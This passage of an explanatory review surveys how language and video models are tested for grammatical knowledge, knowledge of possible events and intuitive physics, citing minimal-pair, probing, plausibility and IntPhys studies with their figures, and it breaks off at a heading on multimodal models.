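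### What the argument assumes

English often allows several wordings for one meaning, such as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents". Hu and colleagues count the choice of wording as part of the message, so that each message has only one string. P(m) then depends on both how often people want to express the idea and how common the construction is. A rare construction therefore has an improbable message by definition, even when its meaning is ordinary.

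The assumption that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message is doubtful for some constructions. The researchers themselves suggest that deeply nested sentences may contain more errors. For example, "The trophy that the athlete who they hired was stolen" lacks a verb such as "won" after "hired". If writers left out the verb more often than they included it, a perfect model of their writing would assign the ungrammatical version a higher probability.

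The framework can also be used to explain away real failures. When a model assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence, a defender can always say that the sentence's message was more probable. To prevent this, testers have to establish that the two sentences' messages match before they see the model's probabilities. Embedding distance is an imperfect check, because a grammatical error may itself change the embedding.

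The tester's labels may be wrong too. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), template-generated pairs sometimes have labels that native speakers disagree with. Using a language model to remove bad pairs is cheaper than asking people, but if that model ranks the sentences in each pair the same way as the model under test, it removes exactly the pairs that the tested model would have failed.

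The largest gap is between the text and the model. The equation describes how people produce sentences, and g is a property of their attempts. A model can match the resulting probabilities without anything inside it corresponding to g. A correct preference in a well-made pair therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that contrast, but not that it represents grammaticality as distinct from likelihood, the claim Katzir denies. In a revised version of their 2025 study, Leivada and colleagues observe that Hu's team has softened its earlier position by accepting that message probability can outweigh grammaticality.

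### Asking the model

A tester can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models about 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, ten times each. The models' answers were correct 57.2% of the time and "yes" 74.7% of the time, and they often changed when the question was repeated. Eighty native speakers did much better.

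Hu, Mahowald and colleagues instead wrote a matched partner for each sentence and compared each pair's probabilities. Two of the same models scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding (clauses nested inside each other), on which people scored only 47.1%. One of them, text-davinci-003, was 56% accurate when Dentella and colleagues asked it directly, 58% accurate with the best surprisal threshold, and nearly perfect on most types of pair when pairs were compared. The model and the original sentences were the same throughout, so the differences come from the method.

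The 2024 study also repeated the direct questions using the human participants' instructions, which were to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in three of four models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Some of the apparent errors may have been disagreements about what counts as grammatical, since 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had labelled ungrammatical.

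Leivada and colleagues object that the scoring was generous, for example counting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it ended in C. They also note that the sentences were already online, so the newer models' training data might have included them. Their main complaint is that comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities applies a double standard, which is also the theme of *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024). This is a fair criticism of the claim that models judge sentences as people do. It is less relevant to what a model has learned about grammar, because a model could have learned the rule and still answer the question badly.

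Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared six models' probabilities with their responses to three kinds of prompt. They did this for four tasks, from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. To test subject-verb agreement, for instance, a tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or after a question about which word is most likely to come next, and the two comparisons may give different results. Measuring probability directly gave the best results, with a few exceptions in the word tasks. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

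Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt can't establish that a model lacks a rule. Katzir's duck example is open to this objection because it relies on GPT-4's answer to a question. It also isn't a minimal pair, since "are" and "destroys" differ in meaning and frequency as well as number. "Destroy" and "destroys" would have been a better comparison. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes one way a prompt can fail. Models asked to judge a sentence often paraphrase it first, and the paraphrase can lose the feature that matters, such as the position of "only" in "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes".

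However, probabilities are not always available. OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary word probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs that controls for word frequency, uses ordinary sentence probability as its main score but also includes the probability that a model answers yes when asked about a sentence.

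### Grammaticality inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for the missing distinction in models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the activity at each sentence's last token to tell the originals from the copies, and tested it in six models on three sets of English sentences, including BLiMP. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, but it was worse at picking out the plausible sentence in pairs where both were grammatical. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log probability (0.09 to 0.47), so it wasn't just recovering the model's estimate of how likely a sentence was.

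In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested that possibility more directly in 25 models. Their probe was the difference between the models' average activity for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one experiment, they built it from the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have treated low probability as a sign of grammaticality and failed on new sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

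Probes built from one grammatical rule also worked on others. On average, they clearly beat a probe trained on shuffled labels in 56% of combinations of a training set and a test set, but in only 11% when the test sentences differed in something other than grammaticality, such as plausibility or truth. Li and Kim conclude that the probes pick up a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, with grammaticality the larger part.

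This is good evidence against the claim that language models lack the distinction entirely. It doesn't show that the models use the distinction to predict words, because a probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's output.

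## Do language models tell impossible events from unusual ones?

A model trained on text may learn facts about the world as well as rules of grammar. Researchers can test for this by checking whether it gives a sentence about an impossible event a lower probability than a sentence about a possible one. The result is harder to interpret than that of a grammar test. Suppose the last word of "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor", a sentence that Michaelov and colleagues used, is changed to "stamp". A model that gives "stamp" a lower probability than "doctor" may have learned that stamps can't discover anything. But it may only have learned that doctors are the people who usually discover cures, or that "doctor" often occurs near "disease" and "stamp" does not.

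Possibility, typicality (how usual an event is) and relatedness (how closely a word's meaning is connected with the words around it) nearly always go together in ordinary text, so their effects on a model's predictions are hard to separate. Grammar tests mostly avoid this problem because the two sentences in a good pair express the same message, and the probability of that message cancels out when the sentences are compared. It doesn't cancel out when the sentences describe different events, because their messages differ.

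*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts that early researchers often reduced plausibility to associations between pairs of words. For example, they compared "use" and "fork" with "eat" and "fork" instead of modelling the event of someone eating a fork. This approach had some success because plausible combinations tend to occur more often in text.

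### Negation and role reversal in BERT

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT, a masked language model, sentences from experiments on people. The original experimenters had recorded the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word. This response is generally larger when the word is less expected. Ettinger chose experiments in which the N400 did not reflect something that people notice when they have time to think.

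One set contained sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negated ones. After "A robin is not a", for example, it favoured "bird" over "tree". Adding "not" reverses which ending is true but leaves the association between "robin" and "bird" intact. The N400 had shown the same preference for false endings in people, who know that a robin is a bird. So, at least in people, a surprise score can be unaffected by negation even when they know the fact.

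BERT did much better on sentences that someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger of two versions gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all the natural negated sentences, though there were only a few. Ettinger suspects that such sentences are more common in the training text than ones like "A robin is not a tree", which people rarely have a reason to write.

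Another set reversed who did what to whom. "Served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and a poor one when "customer" and "waitress" swap places. The larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the right order in 86.4% of cases, and the smaller one in 75%. Both sentences contain the same nouns, so the nouns alone can't explain these scores. But the differences were often tiny. When Ettinger required a gap of at least 0.01 in probability, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. Among people asked to complete the sentences, the average gap was 0.233.

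### Laptops that buy teachers

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared impossible events with unlikely ones by swapping the two participants in a plausible sentence. In 128 pairs, the plausible sentence described a person acting on a thing, and the swap usually made the event impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"). In 129 other pairs, both participants were people or animals, and the swap only made the event unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the plausible sentence scored higher.

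| | Possible against impossible | Likely against unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 |
| MPT | 97 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 |
| Structured Distributional Model | 90 | 49 |

The human score is perfect partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible events at least one point higher (out of seven) than the impossible ones. Even so, people found the unlikely events only slightly harder, whereas the language models' accuracy fell by 13 to 22 percentage points.

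The Structured Distributional Model, in the last row, is a much simpler system that records which nouns tend to be the subject or object of which verbs, and measures how closely new nouns resemble them. It got 90% of the impossible events right, so most of the language models' success on those events requires little more than having learned that buyers are usually people. On unlikely events it did no better than guessing, so the language models' scores in the second column, though lower, are better evidence that they had learned something about events.

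A difference between living and non-living participants doesn't fully explain the gap. In another set of sentences, a person always acted on a thing, and the unusual version changed only the thing ("The actor won the battle" instead of "the award"). The models averaged 89% on this set, below their 96% on impossible events, while people scored 99%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still scored well below people.

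Some of the errors are understandable. For example, people's ratings slightly favoured "The dentist assisted the orderly", which the researchers had labelled the implausible version. Other errors are harder to justify, such as the failure of four of the five models to prefer "The craftsman taught the trainee" to its reverse.

Kauf and colleagues also tested whether models scored sentences consistently when the wording changed. Across sentences, scores for the active and passive versions correlated at 0.79 or higher in every model. When synonyms replaced the main words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer" for "The teacher bought the laptop", the correlation dropped to between 0.27 and 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings. This drop can make the models' knowledge look shallower than it is, because the correlation uses each sentence's raw score, which depends heavily on how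 common the words are. A model could prefer the possible event under both wordings and still produce a weak correlation.

### When association favours the impossible event

In all these pairs, the better sentence described a typical event. Michaelov and colleagues added possible but unusual events, and varied whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. Their endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" included the possible but unusual "patient" (related) and "guest" (unrelated), and the impossible "medication" (related) and "stamp" (unrelated).

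They built 154 English pairs for each comparison and 57 Mandarin ones, and tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The paper reports 35 models, but its English results list 40. The ranges below cover all 40 and show how often a model gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one.

| Possible ending | Against "stamp" (unrelated) | Against "medication" (related) |
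|---|---|---|
| "doctor" (typical, related) | 95.5% to 100% | 85.8% to 98.1% |
| "patient" (unusual, related) | 87.1% to 98.7% | 69.0% to 79.4% |
| "guest" (unusual, unrelated) | 68.4% to 84.5% | 16.8% to 42.6% |

The top left cell resembles the tests in which models had looked reliable. In the bottom right cell, where association favours the impossible event, every model did worse than guessing. In this comparison, models give a higher probability to a parking ticket from a brake than to one from an explorer. The Mandarin results were similar. On the corresponding comparison, 25 models scored between 22.4% and 50%, and most gave a higher probability to a student who "baffled" a maths problem than to one who "hung" it.

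The models did favour possible events. In English, they scored well above 50% in the two comparisons where association was roughly balanced, one between words related to the sentence ("patient" and "medication") and one between unrelated words ("guest" and "stamp"). When possibility and association conflicted, association usually had the stronger effect. The preference for possible events may also be coarse. All the impossible sentences put a thing where the verb requires a living being, or the reverse, so a model could do fairly well by expecting a person after "discovered by the". In Mandarin, even the balanced comparison between unrelated words gave scores of only 46.6% to 69.0%.

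The apparent effect of relatedness could be due to something else, such as typicality or word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of all three together on the English pairs, using people's plausibility ratings and a numerical measure of relatedness. Each had its own effect, and that of frequency was large. The researchers regard frequency as a possible confound that needs further study.

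A model might also give the last word, "medication", a high probability because it predicts "medication company", which would make the sentence possible. The researchers put a full stop after every sentence and included it in the score. If a model predicted "company", the full stop would be surprising and would raise the total score.

Larger models didn't do better on the hard comparison, "guest" against "medication". Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models saved at many points during training, in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Scores on the other comparisons rose during training, but on this one the smallest model finished at 29.7% and the largest at 29.0%. Newer models could also be worse. Gemma 7B scored 41.3%, and the later Gemma 2 9B scored 16.8%.

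That is good evidence that increasing model size within this range does not easily fix the problem. However, the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the far larger systems now in use. It also isn't obvious that training should remove the effect, since a related word is usually a better guess than an unrelated one, and using that fact helps a model whose only task is to predict text. People's fast predictions show a similar effect. After a story about an art museum, "waiting in a long painting" and "waiting in a long toothbrush" are both impossible, but people process "painting" as the more expected word.

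### Cakes baked in a freezer or a sigh

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested whether people and language models distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Levitating a feather by thought is impossible, but it is easy to imagine a world where someone could do it. It is much harder to imagine levitating a feather with the number five, which they call inconceivable.

The researchers wrote 70 descriptions of everyday actions, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. A group of 149 people sorted the events into categories (with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones), and another 50 rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

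| Category | "Baking a cake inside ..." | Responses that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. People called 36% of the improbable events probable, which is reasonable for events like baking a cake in an air fryer, since some people do this. They usually told impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated both about equally unlikely, with no statistically significant difference, so they apparently don't sort these events by likelihood.

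The researchers then measured the surprisal of each ending in three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They averaged surprisal over the tokens in each ending so that longer endings would not automatically score higher. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones such as "baking a cake inside grasp". Each step was statistically significant.

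This seems to contradict the failures that Michaelov and colleagues found, and both studies tested Llama 3 8B. The model separated improbable from impossible endings on average in Hu and colleagues' study, but scored 31% on the hardest comparison in Michaelov and colleagues' study. The difference probably comes from the sentences used. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately chose impossible words that were related to the context and possible ones that weren't. Hu and colleagues didn't choose words this way, and a word like "sigh" has little to do with cakes.

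Hu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The inconceivable endings used more common words than the others, which should have made them less surprising. A baseline that looked up word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens also failed to separate the four categories. But that baseline matches only exact sequences, so it can't detect that "oven" and "cake" belong to the same topic unless they appear in the wording it looks up. Association in this broader sense could therefore still explain the results. A baseline that compares word vectors would be a better check.

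The order of learning doesn't settle the question either. OLMo, a model whose developers released copies from different stages of training, separated impossible endings from inconceivable ones earlier than it separated improbable endings from impossible ones. A model might show this pattern because it learned which events can happen, or because it first learned broad differences between topics, since "sigh" is further from baking than "freezer" is.

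The models' surprisal also varied widely among events that people rated as having almost no chance of happening, so it doesn't correspond directly to people's judgments of likelihood, even though it predicts them well over the whole range. Hu and colleagues think the best explanation is that people notice a difference in kind, somewhat as a computer program rejects a request for the square root of a dog. They think word statistics happen to be enough to separate the same categories. They acknowledge that their experiments don't prove this explanation.

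### The same sentence in two contexts

A tester can keep a sentence fixed and change what comes before it, instead of changing the event's last word. Ivanova and colleagues did this in their crossed test, EWoK. For instance, "The ball is moving toward the ground" should be more probable after "Ana dropped the ball" than after "Ana lifted the ball". Because the sentence is the same in both cases, a general preference for typical sentences doesn't help a model pass.

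The researchers tested 20 models on 4,374 items. The best model, Falcon-40B-instruct, scored 80%, while people scored 95%. Llama 3 70B scored 78%, and GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, scored 66%. Scores varied widely by topic. Models averaged 86% on social interactions, such as whether someone who is rude is insulting another person, but 62% on spatial relations, where people scored 96%. The difference between topics remained after the researchers accounted for sentence length, word frequency and the form of the items.

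These results show that the models are somewhat sensitive to how one statement bears on another, and they make it implausible that typicality explains everything. But the human answers are an imperfect standard, because many participants wrongly accepted that a bakery to the north of someone would be to the south after that person turned around.

Text may be a poor source of spatial facts in particular, because people seldom write down what is obvious. One exception suggests that the training text matters a lot. Phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on text written by other language models, scored 92% on physical dynamics, compared with 83% for people, although its overall performance was unremarkable.

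### Text is not a record of events

A low score on these tests might mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that word probabilities are the wrong place to look for it. A language model learns how often people write things, and this depends on more than how often they happen:

frequency in text = frequency of the event × how often people write about it when it happens

Suppose safe journeys are 1,000 times as common as accidents, but people are 10,000 times as likely to write about an accident. Accidents will then appear in text ten times as often as safe journeys. Linguists call this mismatch reporting bias. A model that predicted such text perfectly would assign a higher probability to an accident than to a safe journey, even though accidents are rarer.

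The equation gives zero for impossible events, yet people often write about them in fantasy, jokes, metaphors and philosophical examples. Hu and colleagues point out that "dragon" is an excellent guess after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing". A model that gave the word a low probability would be worse at predicting text and no more accurate about dragons.

This objection is strong against treating surprisal as a general measure of impossibility, but weaker against the sentences in these studies. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication" doesn't suggest a fantasy and is hardly a common metaphor. But unusual possible events are also very rare in text, so it is hard to say whether a perfect predictor would favour the impossible sentence or the unusual one. The model has to extrapolate, and the results suggest it does so largely by association.

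A model could also encode impossibility even if that information has little effect on its next word. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model contains information about whether a statement is coherent before it answers, but leaves open whether this amounts to a concept of impossibility.

### Asking newer models

Testers can avoid some of these problems by asking a model directly whether an event makes sense, but this worked badly with older models. Ivanova and colleagues asked models to rate each EWoK combination from 1 to 5. Some gave nearly every combination the same rating, so the researchers also calculated a stricter score that counts a tie as a failure. On that score, Falcon-40B-instruct fell from 80% to 35%, and Llama 3 70B, the best at this task, reached only 59%. Extra training to follow instructions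 had no consistent effect on probability-based scores.

Newer instruction-trained models are far better at such judgments. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge sets of four sentences that differed only in who performed an action. In one set, the person who catches a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible). GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with eight human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

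The best model still classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly, but people also disagreed most about the cases nearest the boundary. Because these labels are so uncertain, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of events. These items also don't test impossibility, since an event such as a ballerina catching a ball is possible.

Small recent models show little effect of plausibility when testers measure the probabilities they assign. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used ambiguous Turkish sentences in which world knowledge favours one of two readings. People chose a particular reading 26.3% of the time when world knowledge went against it and 65.2% when world knowledge supported it. A Turkish version of GPT-2 chose it 30% of the time in both conditions, and a Turkish model with 1.5 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1, chose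 it 50% and 60% of the time. This result doesn't conflict with the performance of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when asked directly, because the Turkish models are very small and the test relies on probabilities.

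## Are video models surprised by physically impossible events?

Video shows everyday facts that people seldom write down, so a model trained to predict it might learn that hidden objects persist, without anyone defining objects for it. Early tests found little evidence of this. Riochet and colleagues tested their prediction networks on the IntPhys clips, in which objects vanish or multiply. When a screen hid the change, the networks did no better than guessing.

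### Models with built-in objects

At first, the models that did well were built to represent a scene as a set of objects instead of pixels and to predict how each one would move. ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues presented in 2019, converts each frame into a rough list of objects and runs a physics simulation to predict where they will be next. The worse the following frames fit the simulation, the higher its surprise score. PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues presented in 2022, learns from video how objects move, but its designers supply masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. Versions without separate object representations did worse on the same violations. This suggested that a network needs to represent objects before it can learn how they behave.

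The results fit the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that people have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, space and number. Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three psychologists behind the rotating-screen experiment, is a leading proponent. Garrido and colleagues describe structured models as one possible computer implementation of the hypothesis.

In 2022, Luca Weihs, Baillargeon and colleagues moved the tests from simulated to real objects with InfLevel, a set of filmed clips. They measured how far the impossible clips departed from what networks trained to recognise actions normally process. Bordes and colleagues note that this method has given no evidence of physical understanding. That is only weak evidence against video models in general, because a network that learns to label actions never has to predict what happens next.

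### V-JEPA without built-in objects

V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos in its own internal representation, and nothing in its design is specific to objects. Garrido and colleagues tested it on three sets of clips that were not in its training data. Its surprise score was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (another simulated set) and 62% on InfLevel.

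They compared it with VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, and with Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models that accept video and answer in text. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks. VideoMAEv2's low score supports the team's view that predicting representations works better than predicting pixels, but VideoMAEv2 was also trained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each model predicts. The comparison with the language models is even less direct because they output only text, so the researchers asked them which of the two clips was impossible instead of measuring surprise. Gemini gave no usable choice in 10% to 15% of cases, for example by answering that both clips were plausible, and the researchers counted these as errors.

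V-JEPA's accuracy varies widely between physical rules, which its averages don't show. To examine this variation, the team compared five smaller V-JEPA models with 20 untrained networks. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs for every rule on which training significantly improved accuracy.

| Rule | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
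| Objects persist when hidden | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Objects persist when hidden | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Objects follow continuous paths | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Objects on a platform are stable, and fall without one | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Objects fall when dropped | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
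| Objects don't change their motion on their own | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

The untrained networks scored above 50% on GRASP because its pairs contain some surface cues. Its designers intended each clip to be judged on its own, so they had less reason to match the pairs closely. So on GRASP, only the gain over an untrained network can count as evidence of learning.

V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collisions on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. We can learn little from the InfLevel failures, because a viewer can solve those clips only after watching an earlier event that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA processes just three or four seconds at a time. The GRASP failures are more informative and suggest that V-JEPA learned more about single objects than about how objects affect one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions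 may be too rare in the training videos, or too quick for the model's frame rate.

These scores are slightly inflated because the team chose the best context length for each rule. They say they did this because they wanted to know whether the model had the necessary information at all, and because any separate clips for choosing the length would have been nearly identical to the test clips. They also acknowledge that nobody tells an infant which rule an experiment tests.

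### How much video it takes

V-JEPA needed little variety in its training data. Garrido and colleagues trained one model on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, and it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys rule. But they kept computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, which is not how infants learn.

Performance depended heavily on the kind of training video. A model trained only on short clips of actions such as "throwing something" scored close to chance, while one trained on tutorials scored highest. The training task mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification.

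The team also compared V-JEPA with people on a private set of IntPhys clips, scoring each clip by itself. V-JEPA matched or beat the human participants on every rule. Both did worse when the violation happened behind a screen, and their scores on those clips were well correlated.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a general learning method can acquire intuitive physics, so core knowledge doesn't have to be built in. If they are right, this shows what a network can learn, but not where infants' expectations come from. Evolution may have given infants expectations that a network can also learn from 30 years of repeated video. The conclusion also can't extend to solidity, a standard example of core knowledge, because V-JEPA showed no significant gain there. And the conclusion holds only if the model's surprise was a response to the broken rule. On IntPhys, where the scores were highest, the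 impossible clips contained something else that could have raised the model's surprise.

### A flaw in the original IntPhys clips

Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found the problem in how the clips were put together. Each impossible clip joins the beginning of one possible clip to the end of another, so only the impossible clips contain a join. Each original clip has its own faint pattern of image noise, one or two levels of grey out of 255, so the noise changes across the whole picture at the join. When a screen hides the violation, this change happens seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything impossible.

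The team wrote a simple detector to measure how often the join alone reveals which clip is impossible. It finds the first frame at which two paired clips differ, then picks the clip whose still background changes more at that point. The detector does not model objects or motion, yet it identified the impossible clip in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

They then made a corrected version by copying pixels from the possible clip into its impossible partner wherever the two values were within three grey levels of each other. This removed the change in noise and left the physical event. The table gives pairwise accuracy on both versions for several sizes of V-JEPA 2, the later V-JEPA 2.1, and AVJ-WM, the team's own video model.

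| Model | Original IntPhys | Corrected IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |

The models with the highest original scores lost the most. Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not retest the V-JEPA model that had scored 98%, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its score came from the flaw. But a score near 100% on the original clips is no longer good evidence of intuitive physics. The comparison with people is also less reliable, because a person would hardly notice a change of one or two grey levels.

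Untrained networks had scored only about 51% on the same clips, but that doesn't rule out a flaw of this kind. V-JEPA could have learned during training to expect a steady background, and a sudden change in the noise would then raise its error even if it had learned nothing about objects.

Some of the effect remains after the correction. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 still got 83.4% of the continuity pairs and 72.2% of the permanence pairs right, but only 52.6% of the shape pairs. Guessing would rarely give more than about 52%. The gains that Garrido and colleagues found on GRASP and InfLevel don't depend on the IntPhys clips.

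### IntPhys 2

The near-perfect scores led Bordes and colleagues to build a harder test before anyone reported the flaw. IntPhys 2, released in June 2025, has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, set in photorealistic scenes with changing light and shadows. It tests whether models expect objects to persist, keep their form, move continuously and never occupy the same space. In every scene, something goes out of view for a time, either behind an obstacle or because the camera turns away and back.

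People found the task easy, while the models performed close to chance. The researchers first showed people ten physically possible clips to familiarize them with the simulator's output, then asked them to rate the plausibility of new clips on a four-point scale. A majority vote of three people was right for 96.4% of clips in the main set.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
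|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

People and language models judged one clip at a time, while the video models had the easier task of ranking two matched clips. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, as a pixel predictor because it predicts in a compressed representation designed to reconstruct pixels. If that classification is right, its score of 85.4% on the original clips is evidence against the idea that pixel prediction always fails on them, though the flaw may have helped Cosmos too.

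The main-set scores are also each model's best run. The researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings, which matters when scores are this close to 50%. The main set has 506 pairs, so the standard deviation for a model that guesses is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 506) = 2.2 percentage points

The best of twelve independent runs of random guessing would average about 53.6%, almost exactly V-JEPA's 53.8%. Runs of the same model are not independent, so picking the best one probably inflates the score by less than this, but V-JEPA's score is still no evidence that it detected anything. Luck is a less likely explanation for V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. However, when Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose the settings for a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size on a separate set of clips, it scored only 53.8%, which is within the range of guessing.

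The flaw in the old clips makes the size of V-JEPA's fall from 98.3% to 53.8% unreliable, even though the fall looks like the collapse of an ability in realistic scenes. For V-JEPA 2, the fairer comparison is between 69.4% on the corrected clips and 53.8% on IntPhys 2. That drop is still clear, but it is less than half as large as the drop from the model's original score.

### Longer hiding and limited memory

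Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is a large part of the problem. Objects in IntPhys 2 can stay hidden for longer than in the earlier tests, and V-JEPA handles only 16 frames at once. If an object disappears before those frames begin, the model's input contains no trace of it, so the object's failure to return can't raise the prediction error. If they are right, the models may have the right expectation but lose the information they need to apply it.

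One way to check is to test a model with a longer memory. Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained AVJ-WM partly on 64-second stretches of video. To confirm that it uses old footage, they showed it eight seconds of a scene, inserted up to 48 seconds of unrelated video, and then returned to the scene. Even after the longest interruption, its error in predicting the scene four seconds ahead was 8.4% lower than if it had never seen the scene. Yet AVJ-WM scored 49.0% on IntPhys 2. In a smaller version, training on 64-second stretches instead of 10-second ones made almost no difference to the score (49.3% against 48.5%).

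A longer window is therefore not enough. Memory could still be part of the problem, because the experiment with the interrupted scene measured only memory for what a place looks like, which is easier than keeping track of one object that has gone out of sight.

V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did slightly better with moving cameras than with fixed ones, which doesn't support the idea that camera movement is the main obstacle. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two kinds of scene differ in other ways. Movement could still be another cause, since it changes every part of the picture and could hide the effect of a single missing object.

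### Video from children's head cameras

Perhaps the models were trained on the wrong kind of video. Infants see the world from one moving viewpoint, often while someone handles objects in front of them, and most internet video isn't like that. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared the model with three others on IntPhys 2.

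| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | the same head-camera video | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They propose adding information about the viewer's own movements, since children may learn physics partly by acting on objects and watching what happens.

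The experiment is a poor test of that idea because all four models scored near chance, and a test that is too hard for every model can't show which training data are better. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored above 70% on each rule of the original IntPhys, but that advantage barely showed on IntPhys 2. Testing the head-camera model on the corrected IntPhys clips would be more informative. The amount of video is another limit, as the researchers acknowledge. A child who is awake for ten hours a day takes in 472 hours in about seven weeks.

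They also plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of clips. The curves for the possible and impossible versions were very similar, even in the pair that every V-JEPA model got right. When the curves are this close, small incidental differences in rendering can determine which clip has the higher average surprise.

### Multimodal models in 2026

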